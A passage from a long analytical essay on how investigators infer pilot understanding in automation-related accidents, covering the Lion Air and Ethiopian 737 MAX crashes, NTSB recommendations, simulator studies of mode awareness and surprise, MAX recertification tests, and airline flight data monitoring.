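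Before Lion Air 043 left Denpasar for Jakarta, engineers replaced the left sensor because earlier flights had shown speed and altitude faults. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error. After take-off, the first officer briefly engaged the autopilot. When it disengaged, the automatic trim began to push the nose down, and the crew repeatedly trimmed it back up.

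The crew eventually noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and the captain moved the switches to cutout. When he returned them to normal, the problem came back almost at once, so he moved them to cutout again. This test showed that the trouble came through the electric trim. The flight data supports his account. The last automatic commands before each cutout did not move the stabiliser, and later the stabiliser moved without any electric command, which means someone was turning the trim wheel by hand.

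After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude disagreements and the warning light for control feel pressure. He did not report that the stick shaker had run for the whole flight or that the crew had needed the cutout switches. The next crew could have used both facts, and would have learned from the second how to stop the trim.

The omissions also made the fault harder to find. Boeing's troubleshooting guide for an airspeed disagreement listed six possible repairs in order of likelihood, and replacing the angle-of-attack sensor was fifth. KNKT concluded that only the maintenance task for an angle-of-attack disagreement would have fixed the problem. The 737 MAX was supposed to alert crews to that disagreement, but the alert did not work on this aircraft, so the crew had no alert to report.

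### Lion Air 610: the trim inputs and the handover

The captain of Lion Air 610 had 5,176 hours on the Boeing 737 and the first officer 4,286. Before departure, the voice recorder captured no discussion of the previous flight's problems. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted off. Within a minute, the first officer had called out both disagreements and was asking a controller what altitude the radar showed.

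The captain suspected that the airspeed reading was unreliable and called for the memorized first steps of the unreliable airspeed procedure. MCAS first activated about a minute later, when the flaps were fully retracted, and trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The captain then called for the flaps to be extended again. Extending them deactivated MCAS, and for nearly two minutes the crew had to deal with only short bursts of automatic trim.

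The crew then retracted the flaps, and MCAS resumed. The voice recording contains no discussion of that decision. Extending the flaps had stopped MCAS, but the crew probably did not know this. If they had known that MCAS worked only with the flaps retracted, they would have had a strong reason to leave them extended.

For the next five minutes, the captain countered each activation with the trim switch, usually bringing the stabiliser back above 5 units (lower numbers mean more nose-down trim). Meanwhile, the first officer was searching for the unreliable airspeed checklist and reading it aloud. Controllers gave the crew six new headings in three and a half minutes. In the parts of the voice recording that KNKT published, neither pilot mentions the trim.

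The captain's inputs therefore do not show how much he understood. He may have realized that something was repeatedly moving the stabiliser, or he may simply have trimmed whenever the control column felt heavy, as any pilot would. He asked for an engineer travelling as a passenger to come to the cockpit and look at what was happening, which suggests that he had no explanation.

The difference became important when the captain handed over control at 23:30:48 UTC, apparently without telling the first officer about the trimming. Over the next minute, MCAS trimmed the nose down four times, for about 23 seconds in total, and the first officer trimmed it up for about 10 seconds. He pulled on the column with up to 93 pounds (42 kilograms) of force, and the stabiliser went from 5.4 units to 0.3. When he said the aircraft was flying down, the captain, who was talking to a controller, answered that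 it was okay.

KNKT found that the crew had started the airspeed checklist but had not identified a runaway stabiliser, the fault the cutout switches are meant to stop. Their choice is understandable, since the display showed an airspeed disagreement but no trim fault. This explains why they chose that checklist first, but it does not show whether the captain ever considered another.

### Ethiopian 302: inferring the switch positions

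The Ethiopian pilots had access to information that the Lion Air crews did not. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to expand the runaway stabiliser procedure in the flight manual. The new text described repeated nose-down trim caused by a false angle-of-attack reading. If this happened, pilots were to set the stabiliser trim switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight. Regulators, including Ethiopia's, required airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

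According to the *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) by Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, the captain had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX, and the first officer had 361 in total. The captain's last simulator check was four weeks before the Lion Air crash, so it could not have covered the lessons from that crash.

The left sensor failed just after lift-off. The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot, and on the third attempt it stayed on for 32 seconds. Four seconds after it disconnected, the flaps finished retracting and MCAS activated.

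| Time (UTC) | Stabiliser | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | 4.6 units, falling to 2.1 | MCAS trims the nose down for nine seconds |
| 05:40:14 | 2.3 units | The captain trims up for about two seconds |
| 05:40:22 | Ends at 2.3 units | MCAS activates again, and the captain trims up for nine seconds |
| About 05:40:38 | 2.3 units | The first officer has twice suggested the cutout switches, and the captain agrees |
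| 05:40:43 | No movement | MCAS commands more nose-down trim |
| 05:41:47 | No useful change | The captain asks about the trim, and the first officer tries it by hand without success |
| 05:43:04 | 2.3 units | The captain says "Put them up", and the voice recorder picks up a click |
| 05:43:11 | 2.3 units | The crew tries to engage the autopilot and makes two short electric trim inputs |
| 05:43:21 | 2.3 units, falling to 1.0 | MCAS activates for about five seconds, and the aircraft begins its final dive |

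Investigators inferred that the switches had been moved to cutout because the pilots discussed cutout and, five seconds later, the flight data recorder stored an MCAS command that did not move the stabiliser. The evidence that the switches were later returned to normal is even stronger, because this recorder stored a pilot's electric trim command only if both switches were in the normal position, and it stored two such commands at 05:43:11.

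The crew's reason for switching the electric trim back on is less clear. They may have wanted to use the trim switches, since the wheel had not worked and both men were tired from pulling. But they also tried to engage the autopilot within seconds, and according to KNKT's description of the system, it would not engage with the switches in cutout. They may have restored the power for that reason. The autopilot also required little or no force on the controls, so it could not have engaged while they were pulling hard.

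The pilots' first use of the cutout switches is good evidence that they knew at least part of the procedure, but it does not show that they understood why the trim had moved or that it would start moving again. In the EAIB's account, neither pilot mentions MCAS. The captain identified the left angle-of-attack sensor from a fault message only about half a minute before the final MCAS activation.

The aircraft's high speed added to the crew's difficulties. The engines had remained near take-off thrust, and the overspeed warning sounded from 05:41:21 until the end of the recording. False speed data had stopped the autothrottle from receiving valid commands. The only sign was that the flight mode annunciator still showed "ARM" instead of changing to "N1", the mode that controls engine thrust. As at San Francisco, pilots who expected the autothrottle to manage the thrust would have had to notice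 a small piece of text to learn that it was not doing so. The recordings do not show whether these pilots expected it to.

### What Boeing expected pilots to do

Before regulators certify an airliner, its manufacturer has to work out how dangerous each possible failure would be. Boeing classified a false MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". This rating, which depended on pilots responding quickly and correctly, helped determine how much protection the design, procedures and training had to provide.

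Boeing told the NTSB that it had relied on four assumptions, among others. The three flights tested all of them.

| Boeing's assumption | What the pilots did |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognize an uncommanded input and can counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure | The Lion Air 610 crew countered it for minutes without identifying the fault |
| Countering it does not take exceptional skill or strength | The Ethiopian crew pulled with an average of 94 pounds while the switches were in cutout |
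| The pilot immediately trims away heavy control forces | The Lion Air 610 captain mostly did, but his first officer and the Ethiopian captain did so only in part |
| Trained crews follow the memorized procedure | The Lion Air 043 crew did so after several activations, the Ethiopian crew used cutout after about 38 seconds but later reversed it, and the Lion Air 610 crew did not use it |

Boeing had tested pilots' responses in an engineering simulator. Its engineers moved the simulated stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose go down. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator and the rating stayed the same.

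But the engineers had produced the trim movement directly, without simulating a faulty sensor, so the pilots in the tests had no stick shaker and no airspeed or altitude alerts. Boeing said it was interested in how pilots responded to a false activation, whatever its cause. Leaving out the sensor fault removed much of the difficulty, because on the real flights the same fault that moved the stabiliser also gave the crew several other problems to investigate. By the time MCAS activated, the Lion Air 610 crew had been dealing with a suspected airspeed failure for almost two minutes.

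Boeing also expected pilots to recognize continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabilizer, but MCAS trimmed intermittently. It stopped after about ten seconds, or sooner if a pilot used the trim switch, and then paused before starting again, so a pilot who pressed the switch would have felt the problem go away.

Boeing's assumptions were consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance. One FAA guide said that heavy control forces would not last for "any significant duration", because the pilot would immediately trim them away. The FAA had also approved the assessment, so the mistake was not Boeing's alone. Boeing used the same assumptions for the flight controls of all its models.

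### Where the mistaken belief was on record

The flight recorders showed what these pilots did, but not what Boeing had expected them to do. The NTSB had to find that in the certification files. The safety analysis for the stabiliser trim contained the "major" rating, and Boeing explained the assumptions and simulator tests behind it. Without these documents, investigators could have compared the crews' actions with a checklist, but would not have known that the aircraft's safety case depended on a particular response.

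Boeing's belief about how pilots would respond was in one way easier to establish than what any pilot believed. At Strasbourg, investigators had to infer what the crew thought from a descent rate and the digits of the descent angle they had briefed. Boeing had to justify its safety assessment to a regulator, so it had reason to state its assumptions about pilots explicitly. It had also built one of them into the software, since the five-second reset made sense only if pilots trimmed fully.

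The files are still incomplete evidence. The safety analysis that the NTSB reviewed did not include the stick shaker or the disagreement alerts, so it did not assess their combined effect. It does not show whether an engineer had considered them and thought them unimportant or nobody had thought of them. Some of the reasoning comes from a presentation that Boeing gave the NTSB in 2019, when the company had good reason to stress that it had followed FAA guidance. Boeing's account therefore needs the same caution as the Asiana pilots' interviews.

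### Seven recommendations and a redesign

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. In September 2019, before either final accident report was published, the NTSB (2019) sent the FAA seven recommendations (A-19-10 to A-19-16) and asked for a reply within 90 days.

In the first recommendation, A-19-10, the NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account every alert that could accompany a failure, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. In A-19-11 it asked for the same for all other airliners certified in the United States, and in A-19-12 it asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators.

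In recommendation A-19-13, the NTSB called for better methods of testing assumptions about pilots, to be developed with human factors experts. In A-19-14, it called for rules requiring manufacturers to use these methods. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that the existing methods for assessing human error were not very satisfactory. In the last two recommendations, the NTSB asked for design standards for cockpit systems that help pilots find the most urgent problem among many alerts (A-19-15), and asked the FAA to require such systems (A-19-16). The NTSB compared the two crashes with Air France 447, where a stream of fault messages also did not lead the crew to the right procedure.

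Boeing meanwhile redesigned MCAS. According to Boeing, the new version activates only if both sensors agree and only once in response to a false reading, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. These changes are more dependable than a longer checklist because they work even if the crew never identifies the fault. The FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020.

The redesign relates mainly to recommendation A-19-10 because it changes one system on one aircraft. It can't show whether the same assumptions about pilots are safe on other airliners. Finding out requires the wider review in A-19-11 and the tested methods in A-19-13 and A-19-14.

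### The dispute over the Ethiopian report

The Indonesian and Ethiopian final reports both found fault with MCAS, but they treated other factors differently. Indonesia's KNKT judged the system's design and certification inadequate. It also described the faulty replacement sensor, the incomplete report from Lion Air 043 and the accident crew's difficulty managing repeated activations, alerts and radio calls. Aviation Daily's *What The Lion Air Report Tells Us About MAX* (2019) notes that KNKT listed nine contributing factors, most of which concerned Boeing's and the FAA's work.

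The Ethiopian report gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS after a false sensor reading, and called the activation unrecoverable, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The report blamed only Boeing, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023).

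The NTSB commented on a draft of the EAIB's report in March 2022. When the EAIB left those comments out of the final report, the NTSB (2022) published them itself, an unusual step. The missing comments largely concerned human factors, according to AIN's *NTSB Cites Major Gaps in Ethiopian Final Report on Max Crash* (2022). The French BEA, which had read the aircraft's recorders for Ethiopia, published its own criticism in *Safety Investigation into the Accident to the Boeing 737 Registered ET-AVJ* (2023).

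Two of the American objections were about facts. The EAIB listed electrical and flight control faults from before the accident and said that a bird strike could not explain them. The NTSB found that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. The earlier faults are weak evidence against this, since a bird could have hit the sensor whatever had gone wrong on previous flights. The NTSB also said that the EAIB's finding that crews lacked documentation on MCAS was misleading, because Boeing had sent information to every 737 MAX airline four months before the crash, though this does not show what a particular pilot had read or remembered.

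The central disagreement was about the crew's role. The NTSB argued, Aviation Week reports, that proper use of the existing procedures "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane". There is evidence for this. The captain could have trimmed further before using the cutout switches, and less thrust would have kept the speed down. Leaving the switches in the cutout position would also have prevented the last MCAS activation, although the crew would still have had to fly an aircraft badly out of trim.

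The critics were right that the Ethiopian report needed a fuller account of the crew. Its section on the crew's communication, awareness and decisions takes up about two of more than 300 pages. Investigators can ask why the thrust stayed high and why the switches went back to normal without blaming the pilots. They needed to know which parts of the instructions had been hard to carry out, because other crews had received the same ones.

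However, the NTSB's argument shows only that a recovery was possible, not that most crews would have managed one with the stick shaker running, the displays disagreeing and the ground close below. In 2019, the NTSB had criticized Boeing for assuming that pilots would respond correctly without testing that assumption against all the alerts. The same objection applies to any confident claim about what another crew would have done, unless researchers test other airline pilots on the same failure in a simulator with every alarm included.

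## Simulator experiments with airline pilots

The Ethiopian accident involved only one crew, so it can't show whether other crews would have recovered from the same failure with the same alarms. Researchers can put other pilots in a similar situation in a simulator and see whether they make the same mistakes. The BEA's human factors group asked the same question about Air France 447, but had to rely on reports and data from earlier flights.

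A useful test needs line pilots, because test pilots usually know the systems better. The simulator has to reproduce every cue the original crew had, including the kinds of alarm that Boeing left out of its early MCAS tests. The experimenters have to keep the failure secret until it happens, then record what the pilots do, where they look and how they later explain their actions. The experimenters have a large advantage over accident investigators because they control the modes and displays, so they already know what the system did and what it showed.

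### Repeating the Strasbourg descent

*Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) describes an MIT experiment that came close to reproducing the confusion suspected on Air Inter 148. Airline pilots flew landing approaches with the autopilot in flight path angle mode. On one approach, an experimenter triggered vertical speed mode instead, and the aircraft descended steeply below the intended path. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect the high descent rate until the aircraft was well off the path.

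Although only twelve pilots took part, the result suggests that most similar pilots would miss the descent. The 95% confidence interval for the share who would miss it runs from about 52% to 98%. If the MIT displays were a fair substitute for the A320's, the Air Inter crew's failure to notice the descent was probably not peculiar to two men who were new to the aircraft.

The experimenter changed the mode, so the experiment doesn't show how the crew came to be in the wrong one, such as by forgetting a button or pressing the wrong one. The pilots also thought they had commanded an angle, so they are a poor model for the Air Inter captain if he deliberately stayed in vertical speed mode and entered the wrong number.

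### Looking at a mode and understanding it

Pilots can miss a wrong mode because they never look at it, or because they look and don't understand what it means. Sarter and Woods studied the second problem in a 1994 experiment, using a simulated flight built around situations that surveys and incident reports had linked to automation surprises. In ordinary situations, the pilots could operate the flight management computer, which stores the route and calculates the descent. But they also showed gaps in their understanding that could matter in unusual and urgent situations.

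Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) added eye tracking. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) described the design before the results were available. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, each made a one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator without motion. An experimenter acted as the other pilot, and a controller gave instructions by radio. The researchers displayed false modes on the flight mode annunciator three times, and used clearance changes to make the pilots leave modes and reselect them. After the flight, they tested how well each pilot understood the automation.

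In the most revealing event, the researchers put the aircraft into a mode called VNAV ALT during the cruise. In that mode, the aircraft stays level when it reaches the point where the descent should begin. Pilots needed to change to VNAV PTH, which follows the calculated path down. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode in time. Nine of the other 16 had looked directly at the wrong mode and done nothing about it. Many of those who missed the descent were surprised that the aircraft stayed level.

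The BEA regretted that no equipment could record how the Air France 447 crew's eyes moved around the instruments. The 747 experiment suggests that such a recording would be of limited help. For the seven pilots who apparently never looked at VNAV ALT, it would largely explain why they did nothing. For the other nine, it would show that they had looked at the mode, and an investigator could easily conclude that they had known what the aircraft was going to do.

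Those nine may not have taken in the letters, or they may have read them correctly without knowing what the mode does. A knowledge test helps to separate these possibilities. A pilot who can explain VNAV ALT afterwards probably failed to take it in during the flight, while one who can't explain it may have read it correctly. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens concluded that pilots often failed to check modes they had selected or to notice automatic changes, and sometimes saw a mode without working out its consequences.

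A pilot's eyes can also rest on an instrument while he thinks about something else. Casner and Schooler used a 747-400 simulator to study what 18 pilots thought about while the automation was flying, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Mumaw and Billman cite Casner and Schooler's finding that pilots' minds sometimes wandered from what they were looking at, though pilots could suppress this when they expected a short, important period of monitoring. It can also be wrong to assume that a pilot missed something because he didn't look straight at it, since he may pick up the movement of a speed scale from the corner of his eye.

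Gaze still carries some information. Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues found in *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study* that pilots who completed their simulator tasks successfully seemed to look more at the displays that mattered for each task. Timing also matters. For Asiana 214, a record of whether the pilots looked at the annunciator after the autothrottle went into HOLD would have been useful, while the average time they spent looking at it would have been of little use.

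Mumaw and Billman suggest that the right control action may be the "gold standard" of evidence, because a pilot who corrects a mode has presumably both seen and understood it. The action is good evidence in the case of VNAV ALT, which a pilot has little reason to change unless he knows what it does. It is weaker evidence when a pilot could act correctly by reflex, as the captain of Lion Air 610 may have done when he trimmed against MCAS.

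Experimenters can also question pilots during the flight, either by hiding the displays for a moment and asking for the current speed or by inviting pilots to say aloud what they notice. But both methods can make pilots monitor the instruments more than they otherwise would. Questions after the flight avoid that problem but depend on memory, as the Asiana interviews did.

### What surprise changes

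Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 active 747 pilots in a simulator (*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?*, 2015). All 18 did very well when the emergencies matched those they had practised in training, but pilots took longer to respond to unexpected events and had trouble applying procedures they had learned. This is a good reason not to treat a pass in a routine simulator check as proof that a pilot would cope in flight.

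Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, point out that Casner's team did not report checking whether its pilots had been surprised. Their own experiment included this check. Twenty male airline pilots, averaging about 7,000 flying hours, each recovered from the same stall twice, once expecting it and once not. The order varied between pilots so that practice would not favour either condition.

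The pilots first had a briefing on the stall recovery procedure and practised recovering from eight upsets, four of them stalls. In the test, a simulated tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, while the simulator trimmed the nose up. None of the pilots noticed the trim moving. The simulator's trim wheels were silent, so the pilots, like the crew at Nagoya, had no sound to warn them.

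To hide the second stall, the researchers told the pilots that part of the session would study illusions of movement, and included questions about such illusions in the questionnaire pilots completed beforehand. On the surprise run, the pilots expected to climb when they reached an airfield and to concentrate on how the climb felt. Just before they got there, the researchers asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles, so they were looking away from the main display when the stall began.

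| | Expected stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected the autothrottle first | 11 of 20 pilots | 6 of 20 |
| Began by pushing the nose down, without strong roll or rudder inputs | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pushed enough in response to the stall warning and avoided setting it off again | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average time to first response | 2.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
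| Average altitude lost | 1,508 feet | 1,693 feet |
| Average surprise rating, 0 to 10 | 1.4 | 8.4 |
| Average anxiety rating, 0 to 10 | 3.3 | 4.1 |

Fourteen pilots met fewer of the four criteria when the stall surprised them, six met the same number and none met more. Each pilot was compared with himself, so differences in skill between pilots can't explain this. Distraction might explain some of it. Landman and colleagues acknowledge that looking away probably affected the response time and the loss of altitude. It may also have affected the criteria, because a pilot who responds two seconds later faces a more developed stall. One wing may already have dropped, which tempts him to roll the aircraft level before lowering the nose.

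All 20 pilots recovered without coming near a critical safety limit. The experiment therefore supports the idea that surprise can cause a slow or disorderly first reaction, but not that it explains why the Air France 447 pilot kept pulling back on the sidestick. The pilots in the experiment had practised stalls shortly beforehand, unlike the Air France crew.

The physical measurements are less useful for working out what pilots believed. Heart rate rose by about 14 beats per minute whether or not the pilots expected the stall. Skin conductance, which rises with sweating, increased more when the stall surprised them, but this could reflect either stress or mental effort. The pilots' remarks were more specific. One said he had had a different "mental image" of what was coming and had to switch.

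### The revised 737 MAX

Before the 737 MAX returned to service, regulators had to decide whether ordinary crews could manage failures of the redesigned system. Boeing tested four airline crews, three American and one foreign, and FAA specialists helped plan and run the tests (FAA, 2022). Each crew had a captain and a first officer from an airline that flew the MAX. Their experience varied, to represent the range of pilots who would fly the aircraft.

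Boeing chose seven failures that it thought crews would find hard to detect or manage, and the FAA accepted them. They included an angle-of-attack reading that was wrong by 40 degrees, a sensor vane that broke off on take-off, and false trim commands with the autopilot on and off. Nobody told the crews what to do. These tests were much closer to the accident flights than Boeing's original tests were, because they included the sensor failure.

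Each crew faced at least four of the seven failures. The sessions were too short for more, and the organizers also wanted to limit how often a crew met failures with similar effects. Four crews with four failures each make 16 runs, or little more than two crews per failure. Even if all four crews had faced the same failure and handled it, the result would have been weak evidence that mishandling is rare. If a proportion *p* of all crews would mishandle the failure, the chance that four crews in a row succeed is:

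(1 − *p*)⁴

This chance drops to 5% only when *p* reaches 53%. Four successes are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a failure that half of all crews would mishandle. Twenty successes would lower the upper limit on *p* to about 14%, and Boeing would have needed about 300 to lower it to 1%. A small experiment can show that a mistake is common, as MIT's did, but showing that a mistake is rare takes many more trials.

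Besides the tests with these crews, the FAA used engineering analysis, simulator tests with its own and Boeing's pilots, and the service history of the older 737. It concluded that no failure of the redesigned system required exceptional skill or immediate action from the pilots. This is more plausible for the new MCAS than for the old one, because the redesign removed the repeated nose-down commands. But the FAA's description of the crew tests doesn't give the crews' errors or response times, so readers can't judge how close any crew came to trouble.

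A false reading can still set off the stick shaker, and foreign regulators suggested letting pilots silence it by pulling a circuit breaker. The FAA tried this with six of its own pilots in 42 simulator runs. All six eventually pulled the breaker, but not with their belts and harnesses properly fastened, and one had to leave his seat. In one case, pulling the wrong breaker silenced the stick shaker but created new hazards that the pilots did not detect. The FAA rejected the idea. Its pilots were adequate for testing whether a pilot can reach a breaker, though they are a poor substitute for airline pilots in a test of understanding.

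The FAA also had an independent review, *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2022), which examined whether line pilots could reasonably manage the redesign's failures. The board found no objective evidence that a false stick shaker was "hazardous", the rating that would have required a way to silence it. But so few airline crews were tested that the board could easily have found no such evidence even if some crews would have struggled.

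In September 2020, regulators and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union tried out the proposed training at Gatwick. The final requirements included a simulator session in which a false sensor reading on take-off makes the indicated airspeed unreliable. An FAA board had previously decided that an earlier version of the new software needed no simulator training. That decision followed tests in March 2019 that compared how the MAX and the older 737 handled (FAA, *737 FSB Report*, 2022), but aircraft that handle alike can still give crews different alarms to sort out.

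Concealment was a problem in at least one set of tests during this process. One Mile at a Time's *Boeing Tried To "Coach" FAA Pilots On 737 MAX* quotes a report that found a Boeing employee had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The finding does not discredit the separate tests with airline crews. But a pilot who knows which failure is coming does not have to identify it, which is the hardest part of the task, so his reaction time is weak evidence of how quickly an unprepared crew would react.

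### Whether pilots would do the same in the air

Volunteers know that researchers seldom invite pilots to a simulator for an uneventful flight, so they may watch the instruments more closely than usual. This makes good performance less convincing as a result but missed problems more so, because pilots on a routine flight would probably miss at least as much. A cover story helps keep pilots from anticipating the event, and all 20 pilots in Landman's experiment said they had not expected an upset at the airfield.

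Artificial faults cause a different problem. A 747 pilot who saw a false mode on the annunciator might have taken it for a simulator fault and ignored it. The eye tracker would then have shown that he looked at the mode, and he would have done nothing about it, although he had understood that it was wrong. This objection applies less to the VNAV ALT result, because VNAV ALT is a real mode and the aircraft behaved as the mode required.

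No ethical experiment can make pilots fear for their lives. In Landman's study, the pilots were only slightly more anxious during the surprise stall than during the expected one, and the difference was not statistically significant. Landman and colleagues warn that the stress of a real upset could impair pilots much more. If so, their experiment understates the problem. But pilots may also take more care when carrying passengers than in a simulator, where overlooking a mode has no consequences for them. These experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

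A simulator is also only as accurate as its model of the aircraft, and stalls are hard to model. *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* compared three new models in a 737-800 simulator. One matched flight test data, one combined wind-tunnel data and calculations with the opinion of a test pilot who had stalled the aircraft, and one only added a roll to the existing simulation. Ten test pilots judged the models' realism. Nine had stalled a real 737, one more than 500 times, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. They could judge an ordinary test stall well, but their experience is a weaker guide to a descent like Air France 447's, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The difficulty of modeling stalls matters much less for the Strasbourg and San Francisco accidents, where the crews' misunderstandings developed in normal flight.

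### Re-enacting a known accident

A faithful re-enactment of Air France 447 would need two co-pilots at night over the ocean, with the captain out of the cockpit and the same stream of fault messages. The experimenters would also have to decide what the right-hand airspeed display should show, because the BEA could not fully establish what it showed during 43 seconds of the flight. They could run one version with the longest possible blockage of the airspeed probe and another with the shortest. If pilots climbed in both versions, the uncertainty about the display would matter less.

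The BEA's simulation of the aircraft was reliable only until about three seconds into the long stall warning. Experimenters could therefore use an ordinary model to test whether other crews would start the climb, but they would need an extended model, like the one in Landman's simulator, to test whether those crews would then recover from the stall.

Pilots' knowledge of the accident is a harder problem. Many pilots have heard about Air France 447, and in 2015 US and European regulators recommended adding surprise to training for upsets and stalls. A crew that lowered the nose promptly today might do so because of training that the 2009 crew never had. If a crew made the same climb despite that training, it would be much stronger evidence of a problem with the cockpit or the procedures.

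The 2020 tests of the 737 MAX can't settle the dispute over Ethiopian 302 for a similar reason. The crews flew with the new software, after two accidents had made MCAS famous. To find out whether other crews would have saved the Ethiopian aircraft, researchers would have needed the old software and pilots who knew only what the Ethiopian crew had been told by March 2019. Such pilots were easy to find in the first weeks after the crash, but by the time the final report came out in 2022, required training had taught MAX pilots what MCAS does.

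## Routine flight data monitoring: finding confusion before an accident

Experimenters can only test crews on failures that somebody has already thought of. In ordinary service, crews also meet failures and mode changes that nobody planned, and airlines can look for signs of confusion in the data from those flights. ICAO made flight data monitoring a standard for air transport aircraft above 27 tonnes from January 2005. The usual monitoring methods are good at finding flights that went outside set limits, but much worse at finding confused crews whose aircraft stayed within them. Several crews had been confused without leaving those limits before the Air France 447 accident.

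### From the download to the conversation

Airline staff collect memory cards from the quick access recorders, or the aircraft send the data over a wireless link. The UK CAA's *Flight Data Monitoring* (2013) describes how software then searches each flight for events, which are departures from the flight manual's limits, the airline's procedures or good airmanship.

The airline sets a threshold for each event, often at several levels. L3Harris' *Setting your thresholds* (2021) gives the example of a 250-knot speed limit below 10,000 feet. The first level starts at 250 knots, the second at perhaps 265, and the third at the speed where the airline should act, for instance by contacting the crew. In a template from ARGUS's *FOQA Research Brief 2025* (2023), a descent faster than 1,200 feet per minute for four seconds below 1,000 feet triggers an email to the programme's manager, while slower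 descents go into the statistics.

An analyst then checks that the event was real, since a sticking sensor can show 1.3 g on a parked aircraft. The less common autopilot modes need particular care because they appear so seldom in the data that an error in recording them can go unnoticed for a long time. The analyst also considers the weather, the airport and any report the crew filed.

If the event still needs explaining, a crew representative or another trusted person contacts the pilots in confidence, preferably while they still remember the flight. The UK CAA lists inappropriate use of autopilot modes among the events that benefit from this conversation. CAA Oman's *Flight Data Monitoring Programme (FDMP FOQA) Manual Compliance Checklist* (2026) similarly requires airlines to appoint "gatekeepers" who protect the crew's identity, and to define exceptions such as gross negligence.

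The last step is to change something and keep monitoring. One airline's flight data showed a go-around in which the crew took more than 30 seconds to raise the landing gear after selecting the flaps. The airline added go-arounds to its next simulator checks, which helped explain the delay by showing how easily pilots forgot the gear if the monitoring pilot missed the "positive climb" callout.

An airline can also miss a problem by grouping its data too broadly. After a Boeing 767 landed hard at Bristol, investigators found that the airline had an unusually high rate of hard landings on one of the two runway directions there. The airline had missed this because it counted landings by airport. Similarly, an average for a whole fleet could hide a mode problem that occurs on only one kind of approach.

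### Thirteen flights that ended safely

The thirteen earlier airspeed failures that the BEA studied after Air France 447 show how much can go wrong on a flight that ends safely. The flights belonged to five airlines, and on all of them the autopilot disconnected without any action by the crew. The BEA counted nine stall warnings. The longest continuous loss of valid speed readings was three minutes and 20 seconds, far longer than on Air France 447. Yet every aircraft stayed within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, heights and attitudes in which it can fly safely, and every crew got the autopilot and autothrust back.

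The crews had understood the failure less well than those outcomes suggest. Four did not identify it as unreliable airspeed. Two of these thought the angle-of-attack readings were inconsistent, and the other two considered the speeds erroneous rather than unreliable. The BEA found no sign that any of the thirteen crews had applied the memory items, the steps pilots should carry out before opening a checklist. For this failure, those steps include switching off the autopilot, autothrust and flight directors, and setting a known pitch and thrust.

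The BEA could tell this largely from the recorded data. The flight director bars came back by themselves, which meant that nobody had switched the flight directors off. When the autothrust disconnected, the thrust stayed locked at its last setting, in five cases for more than a minute, which meant that nobody had promptly adjusted it by hand. No crew had tried to set the five-degree pitch the BEA was looking for. An airline could run the same checks on its own flights.

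On seven of the flights, a pilot re-engaged an autopilot during the failure. On two of those, the speed readings that agreed were both wrong, so the autopilot could have moved the controls in a way unsuited to the aircraft's real speed. A threshold for altitude or pitch would not have revealed that risk, because the aircraft did nothing unusual.

Thirteen safe outcomes are still weak evidence that an accident was unlikely. By the calculation used earlier for the 737 MAX crew tests, and at the same 95% level, up to one crew in five could lose control after such a failure. But the crews omitted the procedure all thirteen times, which implies that at least 79% of similar crews would omit it.

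These figures were calculated as if the flights were a random sample, which they weren't. The BEA chose events for which it had a crew report, so it would have left out any crew that did not survive. It left out the TAM flight of 2003, described earlier, because it had no crew report.

Omitting the memory items was not always a clear mistake. When Air France queried the procedure in September 2008, Airbus replied that the memory items were only for situations in which safety was compromised, and that cruise was not one of them. But under Airbus's procedure, crews who skipped the memory items still had to make sure that the automatic systems were off and set pitch and thrust from a table, and the BEA found no sign that anyone had done this either. Air France's version had no reminder for these crews to switch the systems off.

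Air France had looked at these events before the accident. Between May 2008 and March 2009, nine of its A330 and A340 captains reported losing airspeed, and seven of them mentioned a stall warning. Two wrote that the failure could be destabilizing, notably because the crew had to work out what was happening. Safety staff discussed the reports at weekly meetings, interviewed most of the pilots and examined the recorded data from some of the flights. They specifically checked that no crew had lost control of the flight path. In autumn 2008, the airline concluded that the failures posed no immediate danger.

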